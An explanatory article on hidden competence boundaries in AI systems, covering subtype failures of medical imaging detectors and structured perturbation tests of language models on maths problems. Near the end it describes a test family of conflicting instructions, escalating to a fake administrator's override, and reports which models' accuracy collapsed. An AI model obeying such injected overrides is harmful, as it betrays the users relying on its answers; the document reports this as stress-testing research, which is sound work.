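# Hidden competence boundaries within a single task, and how AI systems can disclose them

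## What a hidden competence boundary is

An AI system that detects pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) can score well over a whole set of X-rays and still do much worse on patients who have not yet been treated, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) reports a detector with this fault.

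A *task* is a job the system does that is scored as a whole, such as finding pneumothorax on chest X-rays. A *subtype* is a recognisable kind of case within the task, such as a pneumothorax in a patient without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. A *hidden competence boundary* is a line that users cannot see between the subtypes a system handles well and those it fails on within the same task. These boundaries occur both in systems that sort photographs and in systems that answer questions in text. People also call uneven AI ability "jagged", though they mostly use the word for differences between tasks.

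The boundary is usually hidden because nobody labelled the subtypes. A dataset may label both solid and subsolid tumours "lung cancer", although the two look different and have different outcomes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subsets *hidden stratification* and say they may affect model training, model performance and patient outcomes. *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, by Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, traces the term to genetics, where it describes unrecognised variation within a population. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Addressing Hidden Stratification* that developers often don't know the subtypes in advance. Patient records may not help much, since *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attributes such as age and sex miss the main factors behind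 a model's errors. A boundary can also be hidden from users because a developer knows where it is but doesn't tell them.

A system working beyond its competence boundary produces *silent failures*, wrong outputs that look like correct ones and carry no warning. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines the term more strictly, as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score, so the classifier and its safeguard both fail on the same case. A wrong answer with a low score does less harm, because a person has a reason to check it.

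### How it differs from other kinds of error

A detector that finds 60% of cases in every subtype is poor, but it has no competence boundary within its task. Users can see its weakness in the overall detection rate.

Good systems also make scattered mistakes, which have nothing in common that would help a doctor predict the next one. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines a blindspot as a group of cases on which the classifier does significantly worse and which are united by a concept that people can understand. The shared concept matters because, if a test set is cut into enough pieces, some piece will have a bad score by luck. A *slice* is any set of cases that a rule or an algorithm picks out, whether or not it matches a real subtype.

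Failure on inputs unlike the training data is harder to distinguish from a hidden competence boundary. A photograph of a dog lies outside the pneumothorax detector's task, and researchers have built "out-of-distribution" detectors to catch such inputs. An X-ray of a patient without a chest drain is within the task, and the X-ray collection used to develop the detector contained both treated and untreated patients, so the subtype it fails on was not new. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that out-of-distribution methods catch stark outliers but struggle with subtle variations in how a scanner took the image, which lower performance without being detected.

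In a middle case, a subtype is missing from the training data but still belongs to the task. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested this by training image classifiers to sort pictures into broad categories, holding back some subtypes within each category, and then testing on those. On a benchmark with 25 broad categories, a standard network, ResNet-50, got 91.0% right on the subtypes it had trained on and 60.7% on the held-back ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. For comparison, the paper also tested pictures of familiar subtypes, degraded with blur, noise and other corruptions until accuracy had dropped by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 percentage points on the corrupted pictures but by only 9.9 on clean pictures of unfamiliar subtypes. The main models started from random weights.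 Starting from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

### What an average can conceal

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines two measures that are common in this field. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. For example, a system might flag 951 of 1,000 sick people and wrongly flag 5% of healthy people. If there are also 1,000 healthy people, it raises 50 false alarms and its positive predictive value is 95%. If there are 19,000 healthy people, the same system raises 950 false alarms and its positive predictive value is 50%.

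Both measures require a threshold, a score above which the system flags a person. The *ROC AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) does not. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

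All three pool the cases, so large subtypes dominate the results. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 patients who all have the same disease, 950 with a common subtype and 50 with a rare one.

| Subtype (invented figures) | Patients | Detected | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 931 | 19 | 98% |
| Rare | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

The overall sensitivity is a weighted average, 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. Since the rare subtype has a weight of only 5%, the detector could miss all 50 of those patients and still have an overall sensitivity of 93.1%. Another detector with 95.1% sensitivity on both subtypes would have the same overall sensitivity as the first, but would miss two or three of the 50 rare cases instead of 30.

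Whether this matters depends on which patients are in the rare group. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon describe an imaginary cancer detector that matches doctors' 95% sensitivity on a cancer whose aggressive subtype makes up 5% of cases. Doctors watch for that subtype because they know it is dangerous, so their misses fall mostly among the slow cancers. The model's training treated all errors as equally serious and included few examples of the aggressive subtype. Equal average sensitivity would then hide a difference in which patients die. This example is also hypothetical, but the reasoning applies wherever the rare cases are also the dangerous ones, as they often are in medicine.

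### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is the system's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. An image classifier includes this estimate in its output. Researchers can get one from a language model in several ways, which can give different results. They can ask the model for a percentage, read off the *answer probability* (the probability the model assigns to the words of its own answer), or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

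*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. Of all the answers given at 70% confidence, 70% should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

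For confidence scores, *discrimination* means how well the scores separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. The measure is again an AUC, with right and wrong answers in place of sick and healthy people.

A system can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives the clearest example, a model that always reports its own overall accuracy as its confidence. If the invented detector reported 95.1% confidence in each of its 1,000 answers, its calibration error would be exactly zero and its discrimination 0.5. Its confidence would be 2.9 percentage points too low on the common subtype and 55.1 points too high on the rare one, but these errors cancel when weighted by the number of patients. If it instead reported 98% for common cases and 40% for rare ones, it would be calibrated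 on each subtype separately, and the difference between subtypes alone would raise its discrimination to about 0.80.

The reverse failure also exists. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would not change its AUC but would make even a woman at extreme risk look safe.

Cancelling errors occur in real models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models were overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for such differences without fixing the groups in advance. For each region of the input space, they estimated the average of the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence, so a negative value marks overconfidence. Across twelve language models and four benchmarks,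 they found that calibration often varied with the kind of input, though some models on some benchmarks had much the same bias throughout.

For a hidden boundary, discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) is probably the more useful property, because it determines whether a low score can identify the dangerous cases. It also varies a lot with the source of the confidence score. In tests by Matta and colleagues, one language model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.559, barely above chance, while agreement among 16 repeated answers reached 0.825.

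*Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person or another system. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys abstention in language models, where it means refusing to answer. A system that abstains below some level of confidence needs its wrong answers to get the lowest confidence scores. Bungert and colleagues measured this by removing the least confident cases one by one and averaging the error rate of the remaining cases over all the steps. For a skin lesion classifier, this average was about 0.5% on familiar data and 49.3% on images of lesion subtypes it had not trained on. For the unfamiliar subtypes, removing the least confident cases hardly helped, and recalibration would not have helped either if it kept the scores in the same order.

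### Four forms of disclosure

A developer can publish a table of results by subtype. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon want professional bodies to list the subtypes for each medical task, and regulators to ask for results on those where errors are both likely and dangerous. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, also asks for subgroup results with confidence intervals. The intervals matter because a detector's true sensitivity can be very uncertain when there are few cases. The invented detector found 20 of 50 cases of the rare subtype, so its true sensitivity there could be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, adds that subgroups often differ in how common the condition is, which makes some standard measures, such as expected calibration error, unsuitable for comparing them. A table also leaves out any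 subtype that nobody thought to label.

In one kind of *self-report*, a model states how well it will do on a subtype before it works on any case. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, obtain such statements from models that take both images and text. They describe a kind of question, show two examples, and ask what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind the model would get right. If the answer were reliable, a user could use it to decide whether to give the model cases of that subtype.

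A flag on a single case comes later, with the output. The system still answers but marks that answer as doubtful, and the user decides what to do.

When a system abstains, it gives no answer for the user to misread. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a system that predicts, abstains or defers to a human depending on how close conditions are to the edge of its competence, with thresholds that reflect how serious a silent failure would be. If the invented detector passed all 50 rare cases to a doctor, the silent misses would fall from 49 to 19, but the doctor would have to read those 50 scans and the scans of any healthy patients that resemble the rare subtype.

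### Three questions for the evidence

To establish that a boundary exists, somebody has to label the subtypes, score the system on each, and show that the gap is larger than chance would produce, without relying on the system's own opinion.

Testing whether the model can detect the boundary requires comparing some signal from the model with those results. In Kim and Moon's study, the open model GLM-4.6V-Flash predicted 80% accuracy on questions about spatial relations and 82% on visual mathematics, but scored 88% and 52%. Anyone with the answer key could see the 36-point gap between its scores, but its forecast did not predict one. Even an accurate forecast would not show that the model can detect the boundary, because much of what makes a subtype hard is *shared difficulty*, common to most models. A model could predict that part correctly without any information about its *model-specific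 weaknesses*, the subtypes on which it does worse than other models' results would suggest.

Only experiments with people can show whether telling them about the boundary helps. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite habits among clinicians, relying too heavily on a system's recommendations and rejecting accurate output because the reasoning behind it is opaque. Doctors with the first habit might ignore a warning about the rare subtype, while those with the second might stop trusting the detector on the 950 patients it handles well.

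## Medical imaging audits by disease subtype

The example of the pneumothorax detector that does badly on untreated patients comes from an audit of three X-ray collections. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues released a short account of the audit in 2019 and a fuller one in 2020, which adds experiments on ordinary photographs and a statistical detail that weakens one of the medical results. The networks they examined had learned from coarse labels such as "fracture" and "no fracture", and they tried three ways of finding the subtypes within those labels.

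### Labelling, error review and clustering

*Schema completion* means listing the subtypes before the test and labelling every test case with its subtype. It misses any subtype that nobody thought to list. The labelling also takes a lot of expert time, and a new treatment can make the list outdated by changing how patients' scans look.

In *error auditing*, a doctor looks through the system's wrong answers for something they have in common, then labels only the subtypes that look worrying. This takes less work and can turn up a subtype that nobody had listed. But it depends on the doctor noticing a pattern, and a very rare subtype may produce too few errors to form one, even if the system gets nearly all of those cases wrong.

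*Algorithmic measurement* uses a program to search for the subtypes. An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and images in which it detects similar features get similar lists. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the lists for all the test cases in one class, such as pneumothorax, and used k-means clustering to divide them into k groups so that each list lies near the centre of its group. They tried values of k from two to five. For each value, they picked the two clusters whose error rates differed most, considering only clusters with more than 100 cases. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. A doctor still has to examine both clusters to work out what distinguishes them.

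### What the audit found

The hip fracture network had a near-perfect AUC of 0.994 on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A radiologist labelled the fractures both by location and by how far the bone had moved, so the rows below overlap. A cervical fracture runs through the neck of the thigh bone.

| Hip fractures | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% |
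| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% |
| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Moderately displaced | 192 | 100% |
| Mildly displaced | 185 | 98.3% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The network missed about 2% of all fractures, but 9% of cervical fractures and 10% of subtle ones. Its sensitivity was significantly lower for each of these subtypes than overall (p < 0.01).

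The second collection, MURA, contains limb X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal during routine work. "Abnormal" covers broken bones, metal implants, tumours and worn joints (degenerative joint disease). The researchers trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for metal implants and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They think this gap does little harm, because worn joints are rarely urgent or unexpected.

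The researchers were much more worried about pneumothorax. The third collection, CXR-14, has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing network, found that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain, and then labelled the pneumothoraces in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Even with a threshold so low that it flagged half of the people without a pneumothorax, the network would find 99% of the cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

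About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the patients in most danger, those without a drain, were a minority. The test set reflected the patients a hospital sees, so a regulator looking at the overall result would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Positive predictive value also differed, at 90% with a drain and 60% without. Some of that difference may reflect how common pneumothorax is in each group, since chest drains are used to treat it.

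In the pneumothorax test, clustering would have pointed to the drains, which appeared in 17% of cases in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed on MURA, where metal implants appeared in 29% of cases in one cluster and 26% in the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%. A doctor comparing those two clusters would have seen little difference, although the gap in AUC between the subtypes was the largest in the study. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so the pneumothorax result doesn't show that a doctor could have recognised the subtype from the clusters alone. Later algorithms search for subtypes in more sophisticated ways.

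### Four proposed causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed that a model can fail on a subtype because the subtype is rare, its training labels are poor, its visible signs are subtle, or it lacks a *spurious cue*, something that often accompanies the condition without being part of it.

They tested the effects of rarity and poor labels on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. It has 20 broad categories, each containing five kinds of object in equal numbers. A network that learned only the broad categories performed very unevenly on the kinds within them, and the worst kind could score more than 30 percentage points below its category's average. To check whether these differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the labels for the kinds within each category. The variation between kinds fell by 66% on average, so most of it was real.

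They then removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they did the same to mountains, accuracy fell 19 points on mountains and 5 on their category as a whole. Next they restored the pictures but gave a quarter of them a wrong category label. Accuracy fell 5 points on dolphins and 17 on mountains, and again no more than 5 on either category.

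These experiments show that rarity and bad labels can each create a weak subtype, but not that either explains the medical results, where several possible causes occur together. In MURA, degenerative disease was the most common of the three subtypes the radiologist labelled, at 43% of abnormal cases, yet it had the worst AUC. Its labels were bad, with only 60% of the cases in which the radiologist saw degenerative disease originally marked abnormal, compared with 92% for fractures. But metal implants were rarer than fractures and had worse labels (85%), and the network detected them most easily. Metal is brighter than any other material on an X-ray and has sharp edges, so a subtype's appearance probably mattered more than its number of examples. The hip results also count against rarity as a general explanation, since the network detected a larger share of the 29 subtrochanteric fractures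 than of the 81 cervical ones.

The obvious explanation for the gap between pneumothoraces with and without drains is a spurious cue. Most of the pneumothoraces had a drain, and a drain is easier to see than a thin layer of air, so a network could score well by learning to recognise the tube. Untreated pneumothoraces are also often small, and radiologists commonly miss them too. The researchers accept that this may have exaggerated the gap. Comparing pneumothoraces of equal size with and without drains would help to separate the two explanations, but the audit did not do this. For a doctor using the detector, the cause doesn't change which cases it handles badly. A developer who wants to remove the boundary needs to know the cause, because adding more untreated cases to the training data might fix a reliance on drains without making small pneumothoraces any easier to see.

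### How firm the figures are

A sensitivity of 90% on 38 subtle fractures means the network missed about four. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Finding 34 of 38 fractures would give 89.5%, not 90.0%, and the four displacement groups, which together include all 643 fractures, average 98.8% instead of 98.1%. The sensitivities may come from somewhat different counts than the ones printed beside them.

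In the fuller version, the hip subtypes differed significantly in sensitivity at the threshold the developers had chosen, but not in AUC. At a much lower threshold, the network would find all of the cervical fractures and 95% of the subtle ones, but it would also flag half of the people without a fracture. So the weakness on cervical fractures depends at least partly on the threshold, and a hospital could reduce it by accepting more false alarms. For MURA and pneumothorax, the AUCs themselves differed significantly.

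One radiologist, Oakden-Rayner, supplied the subtype labels for the hips and the chest X-rays, and the paper reports no second reader. That matters little for chest drains, which are easy to see. But calling a fracture "subtle" takes judgement, and another radiologist might not have chosen the same 38.

The pneumothorax figures have a small puzzle of their own. If the researchers compared both subtypes with the same people without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two:

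0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.906

The published figure is 0.87. Either the share of cases with drains was closer to 60%, or the comparison groups differed. Neither explanation would remove the 17-point gap, but the exact numbers are less reliable than two decimal places imply.

### Brain haemorrhage

An audit of one network per collection cannot show whether different systems fail on the same subtypes. Bleeding inside the skull is a better test because dozens of research groups and companies have built detectors for it, and radiologists already classify it by location. Blood can collect in the brain tissue (intraparenchymal), in the brain's fluid-filled chambers (intraventricular), in the thin space over its surface (subarachnoid), beneath the tough membrane around it (subdural), or between that membrane and the skull (epidural). Epidural bleeding often needs urgent surgery.

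Two recent reviews pooled the results. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) covered 29 studies of research systems and 16 of commercial ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 studies. Their tables list these pooled sensitivities:

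| Type of bleeding | 2025 review, research systems | 2025 review, commercial systems | 2026 review, all systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 89.0% | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| Intraparenchymal | 90.9% | 94.8% | 95.7% |
| Intraventricular | 88.2% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| Subarachnoid | 79.9% | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Subdural | 86.8% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Epidural | 74.9% | 84.5% | 89.4% |

Overall sensitivity is higher in the 2026 review, and its abstract gives a still higher figure, 94.5%, without explaining why it differs from the table. The two reviews disagree mostly about research systems. For products approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Alexopoulos and colleagues found a sensitivity of 90.7%, close to the 89.9% for commercial systems in the earlier review. For systems without approval, they found 95.5%, compared with 89.0% for research systems in 2025. Commercial products therefore appear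 less sensitive than research systems in the 2026 review, but not in the 2025 review.

The choice of studies is probably part of the explanation. The 2025 pool of research systems includes a logistic regression model with 43% sensitivity and a tool with 74% sensitivity for triaging patients before they reach hospital, when there is usually no scan to read. The 2026 review often had to rely on each study's best model, which its authors say may make the results look too good.

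The averaging method may also matter. Alexopoulos and colleagues converted each sensitivity to log odds before averaging. The confidence intervals in the 2025 review are symmetrical, which suggests that Alhasan and colleagues averaged the percentages directly. For two equally weighted studies with sensitivities of 43% and 99%, the plain average is 71%, but averaging the log odds and converting back gives 90%. When most sensitivities are high and a few are very low, averaging the log odds gives a higher result than averaging the percentages.

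The reviews also disagree about which type is hardest to detect. Alhasan and colleagues name epidural bleeding, and their table clearly supports this for research systems. But for commercial systems, sensitivity was lowest for subdural bleeding, followed by subarachnoid and then epidural, all within one percentage point. The 2026 review also found the lowest sensitivity for subdural bleeding. Its estimate for epidural bleeding was only one point higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 97%, so epidural bleeding could easily be harder to detect.

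Whether systems detect epidural or subdural bleeding better also depends on the test data. On hospitals' private data, the 2026 review found sensitivities of 80.9% for epidural and 83.7% for subdural bleeding. On public data, it found 91.9% for epidural and 89.9% for subdural. Nearly all the public-data studies used the same collection, from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. Epidural bleeding makes up only about 2–5% of cases in most datasets, so systems have few examples to learn from and researchers have few to test on. The 2026 review also set out to cover bleeding not caused by injury, but epidural bleeding usually follows a blow to the head.

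The two reviews differ most on subarachnoid bleeding, with figures of 79.9% and 95.1% for research systems. The choice of studies and the averaging method may both have contributed to this gap. In all three columns, bleeding within the brain tissue was the easiest type, and subdural and epidural bleeding were both below the overall figure.

Even this may not describe hidden boundaries very well. Both reviews report a specificity for each type of bleeding, which suggests that many of the systems had to name the type. The pooled figures therefore probably mix two kinds of error. A system that calls an epidural bleed subdural has still detected bleeding, and the danger to a patient comes from a system that finds none at all.

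A pooled average is also a poor guide to how any one product performs. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimate that a new study of epidural bleeding could find a sensitivity anywhere from 18% to 98%. Alhasan and colleagues list a study in which the commercial system Viz.ai detected 85% of all haemorrhages and 94% of those in brain tissue, but only 44% of those in the brain's chambers. Two studies of another product, Aidoc, found sensitivities of 87% and 69% for subdural bleeding. The review does not report how many patients these figures are based on, so some of the differences may be chance. If the 44% figure is accurate, Viz.ai's gap between subtypes is much larger than any in the pooled results.

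Performance may also fall once systems are in use. According to Alhasan and colleagues, the sensitivity of commercial systems was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical practice than in validation studies, and 13.4 points lower for epidural bleeding. They compared different studies with different patients, so they could not track the same product from one setting to the other.

### Mammography

Studies of breast screening appear to disagree about whether AI performs worse on some cancer subtypes. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things.

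*Architectural distortion* is breast tissue that looks pulled out of its normal pattern, often with lines radiating from a point but no clear lump. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell suspicious patches of a mammogram from normal ones, using images from Emory University's hospitals. The network recognised 92.7% of suspicious patches in the test set, including about 94–95% of those with lumps, calcium deposits or asymmetries, but only 81.0% of those with architectural distortion. After adjustment for race, age, breast density and other findings, the odds of a miss were 2.6 times as high when distortion was present (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.6). The abstract gives a risk ratio of only 1.037, which is hard to reconcile with miss rates of 19% for distortion and 7% overall.

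A patch counted as suspicious if a radiologist had marked it for follow-up, and most of the women never had a biopsy, so a patch the network missed was not necessarily a cancer. Of the 579 patches with distortion in the test set, only 19 were cancer. The result shows that the network disagreed with radiologists more often about distortions than about other findings, and in some of those cases it may have been right not to flag the patch.

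Distortion is not a weak point for every system. In a German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product called Transpara on the mammograms of 15,356 women, alongside the usual two radiologists. Of 36 confirmed cancers that appeared as distortions, the software flagged 33 and a radiologist flagged 24 on average. Transpara was trained on more than 200,000 whole mammograms, including over 10,000 with proven cancer, while the Emory network was given only cropped patches. The studies differ in too many other ways to tell which difference mattered.

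The German results also varied by cancer subtype, which may matter more for patients. Overall, the software found 102 of the 115 cancers and the average radiologist found 87. Almost all of this advantage came from slower-growing "Luminal-A-like" invasive cancers, of which the software found 53 of 59 and the radiologist 40. Among the other invasive cancers, the software found 35 of 40 and the radiologist 36. Among the 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many drugs target, the software found 8 and the radiologist 10. A difference of two cancers could easily be chance, but the pattern resembles that of Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's imaginary detector, whose good average hid its misses among aggressive cancers.

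All of these sensitivities are probably too high. The study counted a cancer only if the software or one of the radiologists detected it, so a subtype that everybody misses would not appear in the results.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They ran Google's system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services, then counted every cancer detected within 39 months. By this stricter standard, the system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. The researchers saw no notable differences between the system and the first reader across groups defined by age, deprivation, ethnicity and breast density.

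That is reassuring about large differences in large groups, but it is much weaker evidence about small groups. Only 21 women of mixed ethnicity had cancer, so each accounts for almost five percentage points of sensitivity. The system's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 points below the first reader's, a difference of one woman, and the confidence interval ran from 16 points worse to no difference. In the most deprived tenth of areas, the system did 7 points better, but the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring such a difference to within 5 points would take 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each group. None of the cancer types in the German study had close to that many cases.

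Comparing the system with a human reader can also hide a boundary. If both miss most cancers of some type, the difference between their detection rates is close to zero and the type looks unproblematic, even though matching the reader does not help patients whose cancers are missed.

The British researchers mostly compared groups of women rather than types of finding. They did look at the size and risk level of the cancers, and the system did at least as well as the first reader on both higher-risk and lower-risk ones. They don't discuss architectural distortion as a group, though there would probably have been enough cases. If distortion was as common as in the German study, where it appeared in 36 of 115 cancers, about 270 of the 876 cancers found at screening in Britain would have shown it. The weakness on distortion at Emory and the lack of notable subgroup differences in Britain are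 therefore answers to different questions, even though they seem to conflict.

### Moving to a new hospital

Kelly and colleagues also ran the system on new patients at two of the services, without letting it affect their care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and by 2023 both the equipment and the radiologists' habits had changed. In the first weeks the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service for further tests, about three times as many as the first human reader, and 12.3% at the other, about twice as many. There was a hint of this in the older data, where the system recalled 10.9% of women on one manufacturer's newer machine, against 6.3% on the older model. The newer machine had produced only 4,692 of the mammograms, too few to have much effect on the overall recall rate.

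Changing the threshold can correct a recall rate that has risen for everybody. It helps less when a system fails on one part of the new population, and choosing the system with the best average does not protect against that either. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied this problem in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They argue that pooling different kinds of cases from a new data source often produces "accuracy on the line", a commonly observed pattern in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on data from the new source. Many researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that spurious cues are seldom a serious problem, since a model that relied on them should do well on familiar data and badly on new data.

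*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT News article, describes how the researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting, measured their accuracy there, and then ran them all on data from a second setting. An algorithm called OODSelect looked for cases in the second setting that the models that were most accurate in the first tended to get wrong. The researchers separated out cases that were simply hard to classify, so that they would not mistake those errors for the effect of a spurious cue.

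They found that the model with the best average could be the worst one for between 6% and 75% of the new data. In the chest X-ray tests, some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at the second. It may seem impossible for a model to be worst for three-quarters of the patients and still have the best average, but it only needs a large enough lead on the rest. Suppose one model is right for 80% of patients in the larger group and 100% in the smaller, while another is right for 82% and 90%. The first model's average is 85% and the second's is 84%. (These figures are invented.)

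The range of 6% to 75% needs some care because OODSelect deliberately selects cases where the usual ranking of models fails. With thousands of models and a free choice of cases, some of these failures could occur by chance. The better evidence is that some of the groups make medical sense. Jarvis reports that models with better overall results did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. A radiologist could recognise such patients and check them separately.

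A hospital with only one detector could not easily repeat this search, because the method compares many models and needs correct diagnoses for the new patients. It could still label a sample of its own cases by subtype and score the detector on each subtype. For a rare subtype, one hospital might need many years to collect the 150–200 positive cases that Kelly and colleagues recommend for breast cancer.

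## Controlled tests of language models on variants of one task

Researchers can write their own test cases for language models, whereas audits of medical detectors can only use the cases hospitals have. The researchers take a question, make one change, such as altering the layout or adding a sentence, and check whether the model still answers correctly. The problem itself stays the same, so if accuracy falls across many such pairs, the change is probably the cause.

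Much of the early work used school maths problems (Golsefid, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, 2026). In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues generated new versions of such problems from templates. Adding one clause that looked relevant but wasn't cut accuracy by up to 65%. Other researchers found that changing only the format of a prompt changed accuracy on one task by up to 76 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that language models made fewer mistakes on questions people find easy, but still made some at every level of difficulty. Users therefore couldn't avoid mistakes by asking only easy questions. All of these scores come from models that developers have since replaced.

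### One hundred problems, 4,473 tests

Golsefid started from the 100 problems behind *GSM-Symbolic*. A language model wrote variants of each problem in seven families, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks rejected 1,200 of the 5,673 candidates. Six families keep the right answer the same, while the seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model being tested should decline or point out the problem.

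The scores below give more weight to tests whose text changed more:

Stability = Σ (correct_i × change_i) / Σ change_i

Here change_i is the fraction of the text that differs from the original problem. The first row is ordinary accuracy on the unchanged problems.

| Family of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
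| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Layout | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Longer background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Unanswerable question | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

The first five kinds of change hardly affected o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, since all 4,473 tests come from the same 100 problems.

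The two weaker models struggled with different variants. GPT-4o mini scored 17 points higher than Phi-4-mini on the original problems but 13 points lower when the problems had longer backgrounds. Typing errors lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 25 points and GPT-4o mini's by only 4. GPT-4o mini had the higher average score, but it could be the wrong choice for problems with long backgrounds. The models also received different instructions about how to format their answers, which may have contributed to the gap.

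Golsefid also recorded a "collapse point", the lowest level at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's score on the original problems. Every model had a collapse point for conflicting instructions. At level 1 the added text was a mild suggestion, at level 3 an instruction to ignore something, and at level 5 a fake administrator's override. GPT-4o mini collapsed at level 2, Phi-4-mini at level 4, and the two stronger models at level 5.

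The rate of suitable refusals or warnings varied widely across the five kinds of unanswerable question. Depending on the model, it was 92–95% for questions with missing information, 78–90% for those that cited fabricated evidence, 36–74% for those about values that nobody can know yet, and 33–67% for those about invented entities. For questions with impossible premises, it was 7–8% for three of the models and 47% for Phi-4-mini. When the models failed, they did the arithmetic and returned a number.

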